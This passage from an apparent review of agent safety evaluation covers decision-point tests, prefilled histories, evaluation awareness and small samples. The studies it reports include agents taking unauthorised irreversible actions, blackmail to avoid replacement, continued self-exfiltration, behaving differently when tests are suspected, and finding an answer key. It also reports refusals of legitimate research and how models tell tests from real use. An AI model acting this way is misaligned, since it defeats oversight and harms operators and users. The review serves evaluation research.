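4. Remove the restriction, let the same agent finish the task, and record whether it succeeded, what the interaction cost, and whether it took an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

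The researchers did this at 1,036 decision points and obtained 3,115 outcomes. An irreversible action was possible at only 218 of the points. Unauthorised irreversible actions occurred in about 3% to 5% of branches, whichever of the four types of action came first. Each type was tested at a different set of decision points, so the rates can't be compared directly. Still, a next-action test would have marked a question to the user as safe, and some branches that began with one later led to a serious error. AURA-Eval would miss these errors because it stops before they could occur.

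Branching supplies a quantity that a next-action test leaves out. For a given decision point,

P(harm) = Σ P(agent chooses a) × P(harm by the end of the run, given a)

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. A next-action test estimates the first factor, and branching estimates the second. Suppose the storage agent deletes the database at once in 5% of cases, checks the connections in 60%, asks the user in 25% and leaves the database alone in 10%. Suppose also that 4% of the runs that begin with a check, and 2% of those that begin with a question, still end with the loss of a database that was in use. If every immediate deletion is harmful, the total is 5% + 2.4% + 0.5% = 7.9%, compared with 5% from the next action alone. If the agent notices one in five of its immediate deletions and restores the data from a backup, the total falls to 6.9%.

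Because the history comes from an actual run, any false belief the agent has picked up is still there when the branches begin. But the method estimates the consequences of each action only roughly. Each outcome comes from a single run, and when Liu, Jiao and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. The tools and users are simulated, and the agents that produced the data used small models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B). Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a saved state can be incomplete. Finally, forcing an action doesn't show how often the agent would have chosen it.

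Branching is also poorly suited to studying gradual failures because it changes only one turn. The researchers used the outcomes of branching to train a controller that chose the type of action for the agent. When it intervened throughout the run, at about 93% of decision points, the agent's average task score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it handed back control after making the same choice three times in a row, it intervened at about 23% of points and the score rose by 0.03. The training data covered only single forced turns followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so a long series of forced turns leads to situations outside the data. Despite its higher score, even the version that handed back control increased unauthorised irreversible actions wherever the researchers reported them separately.

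### Which failures fit which pattern

Failures result from a single decision when the agent already has the facts it needs and can take a harmful action. For example, some agents transferred $500 after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing, and others deleted a backup to free disk space. Evaluators can recognise these decisions in advance and test them many times, and a few such tests can cover much of the risk.

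When a false belief leads to the harmful act, testing the last step is useful only if the prefix contains that belief. An evaluator could write "orders database: unused" into the agent's notes, leave the billing job in the configuration file, and see whether the agent rereads the file before it deletes anything. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many agents would not. A separate test when the agent first reads the file could measure how often the false belief arises, although nothing irreversible can happen at that step.

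Gradual changes of goal, endless waiting and failures to act have no single step to test, so an evaluator has to measure them over a whole run, for example by tracking how the agent spends its budget or how long a process has been running. With a decision-point test, an evaluator could at most make the same request at several stages of a run and check whether the agent's answer changes.

The attack on Hugging Face seems to combine an early choice with a gradual build-up. Stopping the agents when they first cheated would probably have prevented it, but the attack came only after days of failed attempts to get the cheats accepted.

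## Whether a supplied history can stand in for one the agent produced

A prefix for the attack on Hugging Face would consist of days of messages that the tested agent did not write. Most decision-point tests have the same problem on a smaller scale, because another model or a researcher wrote the agent's past turns. Researchers call such text prefill.

An exact copy of the agent's own history would work as well as the original, so any problems come from differences between the supplied history and the one the agent would have produced. The model may detect that it didn't produce the supplied history and disown it. Or it may accept the history and respond to a situation that its own choices would have avoided.

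### Agents that would not have got there

Suppose the storage company runs two versions of its agent on 5,000 tasks each. The careful version checks every old log and cache first, usually finds enough space there, and rarely reaches the orders database. The hasty version starts with the largest items.

| Version | Tasks | Visits to the database | Visits ending in deletion | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
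| Careful | 5,000 | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Hasty | 5,000 | 180 | 25% | 45 |
| Both | 10,000 | 200 | 23% | 46 |

An evaluator who places both versions in front of the database equally often gets the average of 5% and 25%, which is 15%. The rate in real use is 23%, because the hasty version makes nine visits out of ten. The correction is to weight each version by how often it arrives:

commit rate among arrivals = Σ (share of tasks × visit rate × commit rate) ÷ Σ (share of tasks × visit rate)

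The 15% figure could instead be too high. This would happen if the hasty version tended to give up early and the careful one kept searching until it had freed enough space, because most visits would then come from the careful version.

Runs of a single model differ in the same way. One starts with a sensible plan and another with a guess, and the steps that led the agent to the database are in its history when it decides what to do. A prefix replaces all these histories with one. If the prefix shows a cautious start, the test measures what the model does after a cautious start, even if such starts rarely lead to the database. Repeating the test fifty times doesn't fix this, since every repetition begins with the same text.

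The problem also comes up in training. *SAPD* (2026) describes a way to train agents on recorded runs. At each step the current model writes a new response, but the response is never executed, so the history always comes from the recording. *SAPD* does not claim to cover the histories that the model would produce itself.

A shared history makes models easier to compare. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), every model continues from the same opening steps of another model's run. The researchers checked that these steps did not give away the solution, though the steps might point to relevant files. That help is small in a test of skill but could matter much more in a test of caution, because if the prefix already includes opening the billing job's configuration file, the model no longer has to take that careful step itself.

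*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones, offers a partial remedy. When the tested model chooses exactly the same action as the recording, the researchers put the model's own reasoning into the history. Otherwise, they use the recording. The history becomes more like the model's own for as long as the model keeps to the recorded path, but a model that would have gone somewhere else is still tested on a decision it would not have faced.

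The effect of supplying a history depends on how much the tested agent differs from the one that produced it. Williams and colleagues studied neighbouring versions of one model in ordinary chat and found that the test environment caused most of the largest forecast errors. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for agents facing irreversible actions.

### Whether models notice text they did not write

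*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell their own past output from text that someone has inserted or edited. The experiments mostly used trivial questions, because when a model backs away from a harmful plan in its history, observers can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it spotted the insertion or just objects to the plan.

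GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, with seven paraphrases of each. The researchers kept only the questions that the tested model answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer into an unfinished piece of reasoning, about the first 25 words of the reply, or a complete earlier turn.

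The study measured detection and resistance separately. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, says that some of its earlier text was not its own. Resistance means that its final answer departs from the inserted position, whether or not it remarks on the insertion. With altered reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on detection and resisted in 48.6% of cases.

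The first of these figures is easy to misread. Balanced accuracy is an average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted text disowned + share of own text claimed)

Claude Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own text, so it must have detected only about 35% of the insertions. A model that labelled all the text as its own would score 50%.

Detection and resistance often came apart, as the table shows for Claude Opus 4.5.

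| Where the text went | Noticed but went along with it | Resisted without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The complete earlier turn is the closest of these to a decision-point prefix. The model noticed only about 9% of such insertions, but in another 28% of cases it went back to its usual answer while still claiming to have written the inserted turn. An evaluator who asked the model whether it had written the prefix, and trusted a yes, would miss most of the cases in which the model did not go along with the supplied history.

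Detection and resistance depend on different features of the inserted text. Having another model rephrase the text raised the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would detect it almost fivefold but had little effect on resistance. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of about 32 and the odds of detection by a factor of less than 2. These results are fairly encouraging for replay, since another model's style seems to have little effect on what the tested model does next, but less so for invented histories that lead up to misconduct, because their content is far out of character.

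Wang and colleagues also tried questions about ethics and power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy on detection fell to 52.7%, close to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, in one case dismissing its supposed first answer as overthinking. An agent that found a bad plan in its genuine history might react the same way, so resistance alone doesn't show that a test has failed.

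Detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers question the model. With the most effective questioning, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the altered reasoning. Rates also depend on how well the inserted text imitates the model's writing. When its writer had five of the model's real answers to imitate, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two places.

Models seldom mention tampering unprompted. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. However, the conversations didn't involve tools, and a model can change what it does without commenting on the tampering.

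### Tests that begin after the misconduct

Anthropic's test with old coding sessions stops just before the destructive action. A continuation test starts later, when the history already shows the model misbehaving, and measures whether the model continues. Evaluators want to know this because an agent that misbehaves once may correct itself or go further.

Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or stealing a model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them for realism until they passed. The researchers cut each transcript before a late message containing misconduct and had the tested model write one message in its place. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the new message continued the misconduct and whether it admitted the earlier actions were wrong.

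Newer models were more likely to avoid continuing. GPT-5.2 did so in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Admissions were rarer, with Claude Opus 4.5 making one in about 48% of cases and most models in fewer than 10%. This gap matters because if an agent stops copying data to an outsider without saying so, the operator won't know that some of it has already been sent.

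Newer models may score better because they behave better, but they may also be better at recognising that a history is not their own or that they are being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages, it disowned them in 88% of the transcripts. It may have recognised that the messages were not its own, or it may be inclined to deny anything shameful. The researchers had no transcripts of serious misconduct that Claude Opus 4.5 had really committed, so they could not check how often it would disown those.

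In their tests on harmless transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly all the coding runs from other models as not its own, but it also gave that label to most of its own successful runs. Without its own runs as a control, it would have looked excellent at detecting runs it had not produced.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. When Gemini was shown a run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with a passing test, it claimed the run and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". A model that takes credit for good work may also disown bad work, which would inflate the 88%.

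Inspect, AISI's evaluation tool, introduced another distortion by attaching hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. Researchers could not see the tags in Inspect's viewer, but the tested model could, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that the messages weren't its own. Leaving the tags in shifted its rate of attribution by 24 points on chat logs. On coding runs, the rate moved about 8 points the other way, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition this could be chance. Evaluators can catch such faults by reading the raw text sent to the model.

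A continuation test makes a model look safer than it is if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it did not produce the history. A model that accepts the history as its own can behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported that the model generally continued an attempt to copy itself elsewhere once it believed it had begun one. They also note that Kirk, Souly and colleagues (2026) later developed a similar continuation set-up in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*.

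### A permission that outlives its task

Agents that keep notes write part of their own history, and a supplied prefix may leave that part out or get it wrong. In one of many experiments in *The Memory Trap*, an agent deleted eleven years of correspondence after reading an old note.

The researchers began with 20 small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, in one of six phrasings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote itself a note. Each model went through 120 such sessions, one for each combination of chore and phrasing.

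In a new session, the agent received the note and a higher-stakes task. A judge model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at a median of 9. In one later task, the user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent's standing instructions were to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

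For comparison, the researchers also ran the tasks either with no memory or with a full transcript of the chore in place of the note. The table shows how often each model acted without asking in 100 coding scenarios where it should have asked.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11% | 49% |
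| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 2% | 5% |

Results were similar in a hundred everyday scenarios, such as cancelling a care visit, and in a further set where the agent had no user to ask but could run an optional check. In the set without a user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 often skipped the check after reading a note about not asking for confirmation, even though the check would not have bothered anyone.

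The difference between the last two columns bears most directly on supplied histories. Both conditions carry over the same kind of session, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely more than twice as often after reading its own summary note. A test writer who pasted in an accurate record of the chore would badly underestimate this rate. The gap almost vanished for Claude Opus 4.8, and when the task was to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of cases with either form of memory.

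One reason for the gap is that the notes dropped the conditions attached to the permission. Of 599 notes, 93% were rated broader than what the user had said, on a five-level scale. According to one note, the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But an evaluator could not have identified the dangerous notes by reading them, because those rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe action in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest.

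Models also write different notes. Between 69% and 94% of the Claude models' permission notes stated a standing rule, but only 15% of GPT-5.6's did. An evaluator who gives one model's notes to another therefore changes both the history and the model reading it. Each model in these experiments read only its own notes, so the figures can't separate a tendency to write careless notes from a tendency to follow them.

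The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this failure, and they say the results do not measure how often it occurs in deployment. The sessions were short and scripted, and the note loaded automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have to find the relevant note among hundreds. To apply the figures, an operator would need to know how often users let an agent skip confirmation on a minor task and later give it a serious one.

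### Money already spent

People who have made a bad investment often put in more money, partly to justify the first decision. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. If agents did the same, a test that supplied somebody else's early decisions would make them look more willing to stop than they are in their own runs.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. In half of 2,000 trials, the model chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million. In the other half, it was told that a predecessor had made the choice. In both cases, it then saw how the chosen division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

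When the division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first decision itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. When the division had done well, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. Making the first decision itself therefore changed the model's allocation by about half a million dollars at most. After bad results, it made the model slightly less willing to keep funding the division, which is the reverse of the human pattern. On this evidence, an inherited decision is a fairly good substitute for the model's own.

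However, the two conditions differed in more than who made the first choice. A model that had made that choice was also told that its job depended on good judgment. The predecessor's choice was random, while the model's own was not, so the two groups may have differed in which division they were funding. A written case with a five-year gap is also a poor match for the situation of an agent that has spent six hours on a failing database migration.

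In another of their experiments, an invented past seemed to have a much larger effect. The model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than two decades, owned stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. Over 2,000 trials the model gave this division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, although it had made no earlier decision. No comparison group received the same case without these pressures, and the stock options alone give the character a selfish reason to favour the division.

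Barkett and colleagues also had pairs of agents discuss an investment that had gone badly. They report escalation in 99.2% of discussions between equals and in 46.2% of those where one agent had the final say. The published figures are inconsistent. The table also lists these two numbers as the average share of money going to one division, which would make the overall average about 73%, but it lists that average as 48.7%.

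The researchers caution that they used hypothetical investments and a single model, and that the executive's predicament is extreme and may not resemble typical deployments. The executive's case is still a useful warning for someone writing a prefix, because a few sentences about what the agent has at stake may influence its decision more than who made the earlier choices.

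## Whether agents act differently when they suspect a test

Raising the stakes in a prefix can also affect an agent's decision by making the situation look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. People often conflate three claims about it: that models can tell tests from real use, that they do so without prompting, and that this changes what they do. Only the third would bias the commit rate, because an agent that recognises every test but behaves the same way still gives an accurate result.

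The size of the bias also depends on how often the agent suspects a test in real use. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings, then

test rate − real rate = (share of test visits with suspicion − share of real visits with suspicion) × (commit rate with suspicion − commit rate without)

Suppose the storage agent deletes the database on 2% of visits when it suspects a test and on 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 60% of test visits and 5% of real ones, it will delete the database on 5.2% of test visits and 9.6% of real ones. This bias disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't change how often it deletes the database.

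### Telling tests from real use

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) examines the first two claims. AISI gave four models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they would recognise the test. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which the report calls Opus 4.5 Preview.

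The researchers started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the evaluator, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands. Without enough guidance, the evaluator tends to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. The researchers therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and used them to rebuild Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long histories. In the new harness, the evaluator still invented the results, but the tested model had detailed instructions and the tools of a real product.

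Each sabotage scenario combined four choices:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or, for comparison, improving its mathematics
- the task, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the agent worked alone or with a user

An agent may suspect a test because its environment seems fake, for example when a command returns an implausible result. The task may also raise suspicion, since few real users ask a model to help retrain itself. To separate the two causes, Souly and colleagues took records of AISI's own work with Claude Code, had a language model summarise each job, and ran the same jobs through the rebuilt harness. Because the tasks matched, the remaining differences came mostly from the environment.

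They then showed each Claude model a real session and a re-run and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models scored below 50%. This suggests that the harness is fairly realistic, although a score well below 50% would mean that a model can tell the sessions apart but mislabels them. Differences in style may also have affected the scores, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged its own re-runs.

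Even in the same harness, every Claude model rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real sessions, often citing the high stakes and sensitivity of the situation, a clue that better software can't remove.

Most other tests are far easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own trajectories from production and from a range of existing tests. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories from every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. It judged largely by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The production conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. It classed replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate, or no more than about 14%.

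### Suspicion without prompting

A classifier asked directly whether a finished trajectory is a test is better placed to spot one than an agent in the middle of a job. In AISI's sabotage scenarios, Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

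These figures include passing and hypothetical remarks, and models often went on to reason as though the situation were real. On the other hand, when a model became suspicious, Petri's evaluator could rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Rates of suspicion were generally lower in the final version of each conversation, so counting only those versions would make the test look more convincing than it was.

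Models also reason about how they might be graded, even when they don't explicitly call the situation a test. Williams and colleagues looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process, in two groups of alignment tests. They found it in 62% of trajectories in one group and 76% in the other, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. Explicit statements that the situation was an alignment test appeared in only 1.2% to 26.8% of the test trajectories, and in 0.018% of production conversations.

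A model may detect a test without writing anything about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a user or an evaluator. They then tested the probes on real chats and questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random chat more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

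At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the questions the probe scored as most test-like were barely more likely to prompt a remark about being tested. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length, so the probe may have partly detected those differences.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that bears more directly on irreversible actions. Anthropic used a method for interpreting a model's internal activity and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding. The rate was about 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in real chats. The comparison with chats exaggerates the difference between tests and comparable real tasks, because few people ask a chatbot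 to do anything destructive to a live server.

Agents may suspect a test more often when given a single decision point than during a longer run. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous robot tasks, either as a single question or as a simulation in which the model controlled the robot step by step. Among episodes with readable reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of the single questions and 6% of the simulations. Most of the episodes in which a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so this pattern may not hold for other models.

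### Whether suspicion changes the action

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that manipulate models' suspicion directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, suppressed or induced models' reasoning about being tested. As Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they induced it. A test that models recognise therefore underestimates how often they act covertly.

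OpenAI and Apollo also found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models getting better at detecting tests. However, editing a model's reasoning can have side effects, since models sometimes notice text they did not write.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) produced a more dramatic figure that is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair, which gave it the means to blackmail him. The researchers added a notice telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should think about which before continuing. They ran this version 500 times.

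| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

The difference is a correlation, because the researchers didn't decide in which runs the model would treat the situation as real. The model reached that conclusion itself, and whatever led it there may also have led it to blackmail. Suppose that in 400 of 500 runs the model reasons carefully and never blackmails, and that it calls the situation a test in 380 of them. In the other 100 runs it reasons hastily and blackmails 70% of the time whatever it believes, and it calls the situation real in 80 of them. The blackmail rate is then 56% when the model calls the situation real and 3.5% when it calls it a test, although the belief has no effect.

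A model's inclination to blackmail could also come first and lead it to rationalize treating the emergency as real. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, and says it can't be sure of any conclusion here.

A comparison between runs with and without the notice is closer to an experiment, because the researchers chose when to include it. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on whether the scenario also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the figures in the table imply an overall rate between 16% and 30%. The notice evidently made a large difference, but it both raised the possibility of a test and made the model stop to think. Even when the model concluded that the scenario was real, it blackmailed less often than in runs without the notice, so its final verdict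 probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

In *HarvestBench* (2026), a game in which an agent can give something up to avoid killing animals during a harvest, researchers told models only that they were in an evaluation and that someone was recording their actions. Over 30 runs, this cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 killed animals from 19% to 10% (p = 0.009). It had no clear effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 (p = 0.34). When the researchers also told the models that the treatment of animals would affect their score, both models' rates fell below 1%.

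Knowing what a test measures therefore seems to affect an agent's behaviour much more than knowing that it is being tested. This is a concern for decision-point tests because they usually end on a single dangerous action, which makes it easy for the agent to guess what the evaluator is looking for. It is harder to guess in a long coding job with one questionable deletion in the middle.

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. This correlation is in the expected direction, but suspicion doesn't always make behaviour safer. In one episode, a model recognised the simulation, considered that refusing might be the correct answer, decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was facing, found the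 answer key and used it.

The wider literature is just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that altered models' internal sense of being tested, with effects that differed in size and direction between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only weak links between detecting a test and behaving differently in one, though it examined the effect on behaviour in depth for just one model. Because the effects vary, evaluators can't assume that a standard correction for test awareness, such as doubling every measured rate, will work.

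### Which results survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues rank safety claims by how well they hold up when a model behaves differently in tests. The most robust is a claim that a model can do something, since a model that deleted a database in a test is clearly able to. A claim about how often it does so is weaker, but can still give an upper or lower bound if the direction of the bias is known. The most fragile is a claim that harm stays below some limit. For example, suppose a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, which is over the limit.

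To detect a model that behaves well only in tests, an evaluator has to compare its behaviour on the same task in a setting that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, because running more tests of the same kind can't reveal the difference.

AISI's main safety result is that Souly and colleagues confirmed no case of sabotage by any of the four models. A judge model flagged a small share of conversations, but all the flagged ones that people read were false alarms. The result is fragile because the models could still recognise the scenarios as tests when asked, and Souly and colleagues accept that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody would catch it.

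Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview also often refused the research outright, which left them fewer opportunities to sabotage it. The refusals, at least, happened outside tests too. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI's staff with real work, once when asked to format the descriptions of these scenarios.

### Making tests harder to recognise

If suspicion comes from the environment, evaluators can try to make the environment more convincing. Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a method called critique refinement, which improves each message or tool result that Petri's evaluator writes:

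1. The evaluator drafts four versions.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The evaluator rewrites the draft, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the old and new versions. Steps 2 and 3 happen twice.
4. The four resulting versions compete in a knockout, and the winner goes into the conversation.

The table shows how often the tested model rated a test transcript as more realistic than a real one, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

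| Model | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Explicit mentions of testing also became rarer, but all four models could still usually identify the test. The table may overstate how well the method works, because the same model picked the most realistic drafts and judged the finished transcript.

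The paper's second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its traffic so that the evaluator can supply the responses. On a set of coding scenarios, DISH raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. It didn't reduce unprompted mentions of testing. Combining the two methods gave the best results on these scenarios, but GPT-5.5 still chose the test only 9% of the time.

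The models also behaved differently in the more realistic tests. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually, often after its own reasoning had identified the problem. In the ordinary versions, the evaluator tended to state the harm openly, and the model refused. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator unasked, because the realistic versions no longer combined documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to ignore it and no one to raise it with.

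These changes don't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the scenarios changed in other ways as they became more realistic. Adding realism can also move a test away from the decision it was meant to examine. For GPT-5.5, a measure of how well the tests kept to their intended purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator testing whether an agent deletes a database needs to check that the more realistic version still gives the agent a reason to delete it.

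Greater realism can also reduce misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) on Google's Gemini agents, in which measured sabotage fell close to zero when the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. An artificial scenario can therefore overstate the danger, for example if the agent treats it as a puzzle to solve.

An easier remedy is to set aside every run in which the model mentions a test. In a 2026 follow-up to its blackmail study, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs without such remarks, but warned that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. Filtering this way is reasonable for choosing examples, but it can distort a rate. In the invented example of 500 blackmail runs, the overall rate is 14%. Setting aside the runs in which the model said "test" leaves a rate of 56%, four times too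 high, because it removes most of the careful runs.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can alter it to try to suppress the model's sense of being tested, a method called steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a test of steering on a model trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment made the annotations less common. This shows that steering can work on a habit researchers deliberately created, but a natural habit may be less clear-cut. Strong steering can also impair the model. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B, some settings produced empty answers.

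Replay avoids much of the problem because the conversations are real. However, its low rates of suspicion were measured in ordinary chat, where dangerous decisions are rare. If an evaluator selects only the sessions that lead to such a decision, or adds one at the end, the decision itself may make the agent suspect a test.

### Real decisions that look like tests

Souly and colleagues think some suspicion may be unavoidable. Many of the risks that evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes jobs that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows roughly what people use it for could therefore reasonably suspect a test whenever it gets such a job.

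An agent could also suspect a test on a real server. The storage agent might find a large database that would solve its problem, signs of a hidden danger in a configuration file, no backup and nobody to ask. A test writer would choose exactly this combination, but it can also occur by chance.

AISI replies that this matters less if the tasks are the same in tests and in deployment, because they will then raise the same suspicion in both. If the storage agent suspects a test on 60% of its real visits as well as 60% of its test visits, its commit rate is 5.2% in both, so the test measures the real rate correctly even though the agent is often suspicious. An evaluator therefore only needs to make the agent no more suspicious in tests than it would be in real use.

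This reply covers only suspicion that comes from the task. A fake-looking tool result adds suspicion only in the test, and Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a substantial gap remained even when they matched the task to a real session. The reply also depends on test scenarios resembling real visits, but many tests are deliberately more extreme. The storage company could check the resemblance by taking real sessions in which an agent reached a doubtful database, mixing them with test versions, and having the model classify them all. The 5.38% rate for production conversations can't replace this check, because few of those conversations lead to this kind of decision.

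Even if the rates match, an agent that wrongly suspects a test can do damage in real use. If it believes a server is simulated, it may see no reason to protect the data on it. In *HarvestBench*, one of Google's Gemini models wrote that there was "no real-world harm", which was true of the game but would be a dangerous assumption on a live system. An operator can state in the agent's instructions that the server is real and the data irreplaceable, but a model that has learned that evaluators can write the same sentence in a test may not believe it.

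## What small samples can and cannot show

An evaluator who tests an agent a few dozen times can easily miss a mistake that will recur over thousands of tasks, even if the agent behaves the same way in the test as on a real server. Small samples are common in research on agents, partly because long runs are expensive. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had agents play 23 games of Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. Each game took two to eight hours and cost $31 to $229 in fees. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated desert nine times in its main pilot, with 25 agents that needed water to survive and could rewrite their own descriptions of their moral limits.

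### Counting scenarios, trials and models

The size of a study depends on how many scenarios it covers, how many models it tests, and how many times it runs each model on each scenario. The table lists these numbers separately for ten studies.

| Study | Scenarios | Trials | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | 1,249 items from 157 seeds | 1 per item and model | 20 |
| Liu and colleagues, *AGENTABSTAIN* | 263 pairs of tasks | 1 per task and model (3 for two models) | 17 |
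| *The Memory Trap* | 300 high-stakes tasks | 120 per task with notes, for two models | 6 |
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million conversations | 1 reply each | 4 |
| AISI, cyber ranges | 2 | 122 runs in all | 7 |
| Anthropic, blackmail test with the notice | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| Barkett and colleagues, first experiment | 1 business case | 2,000 | 1 |
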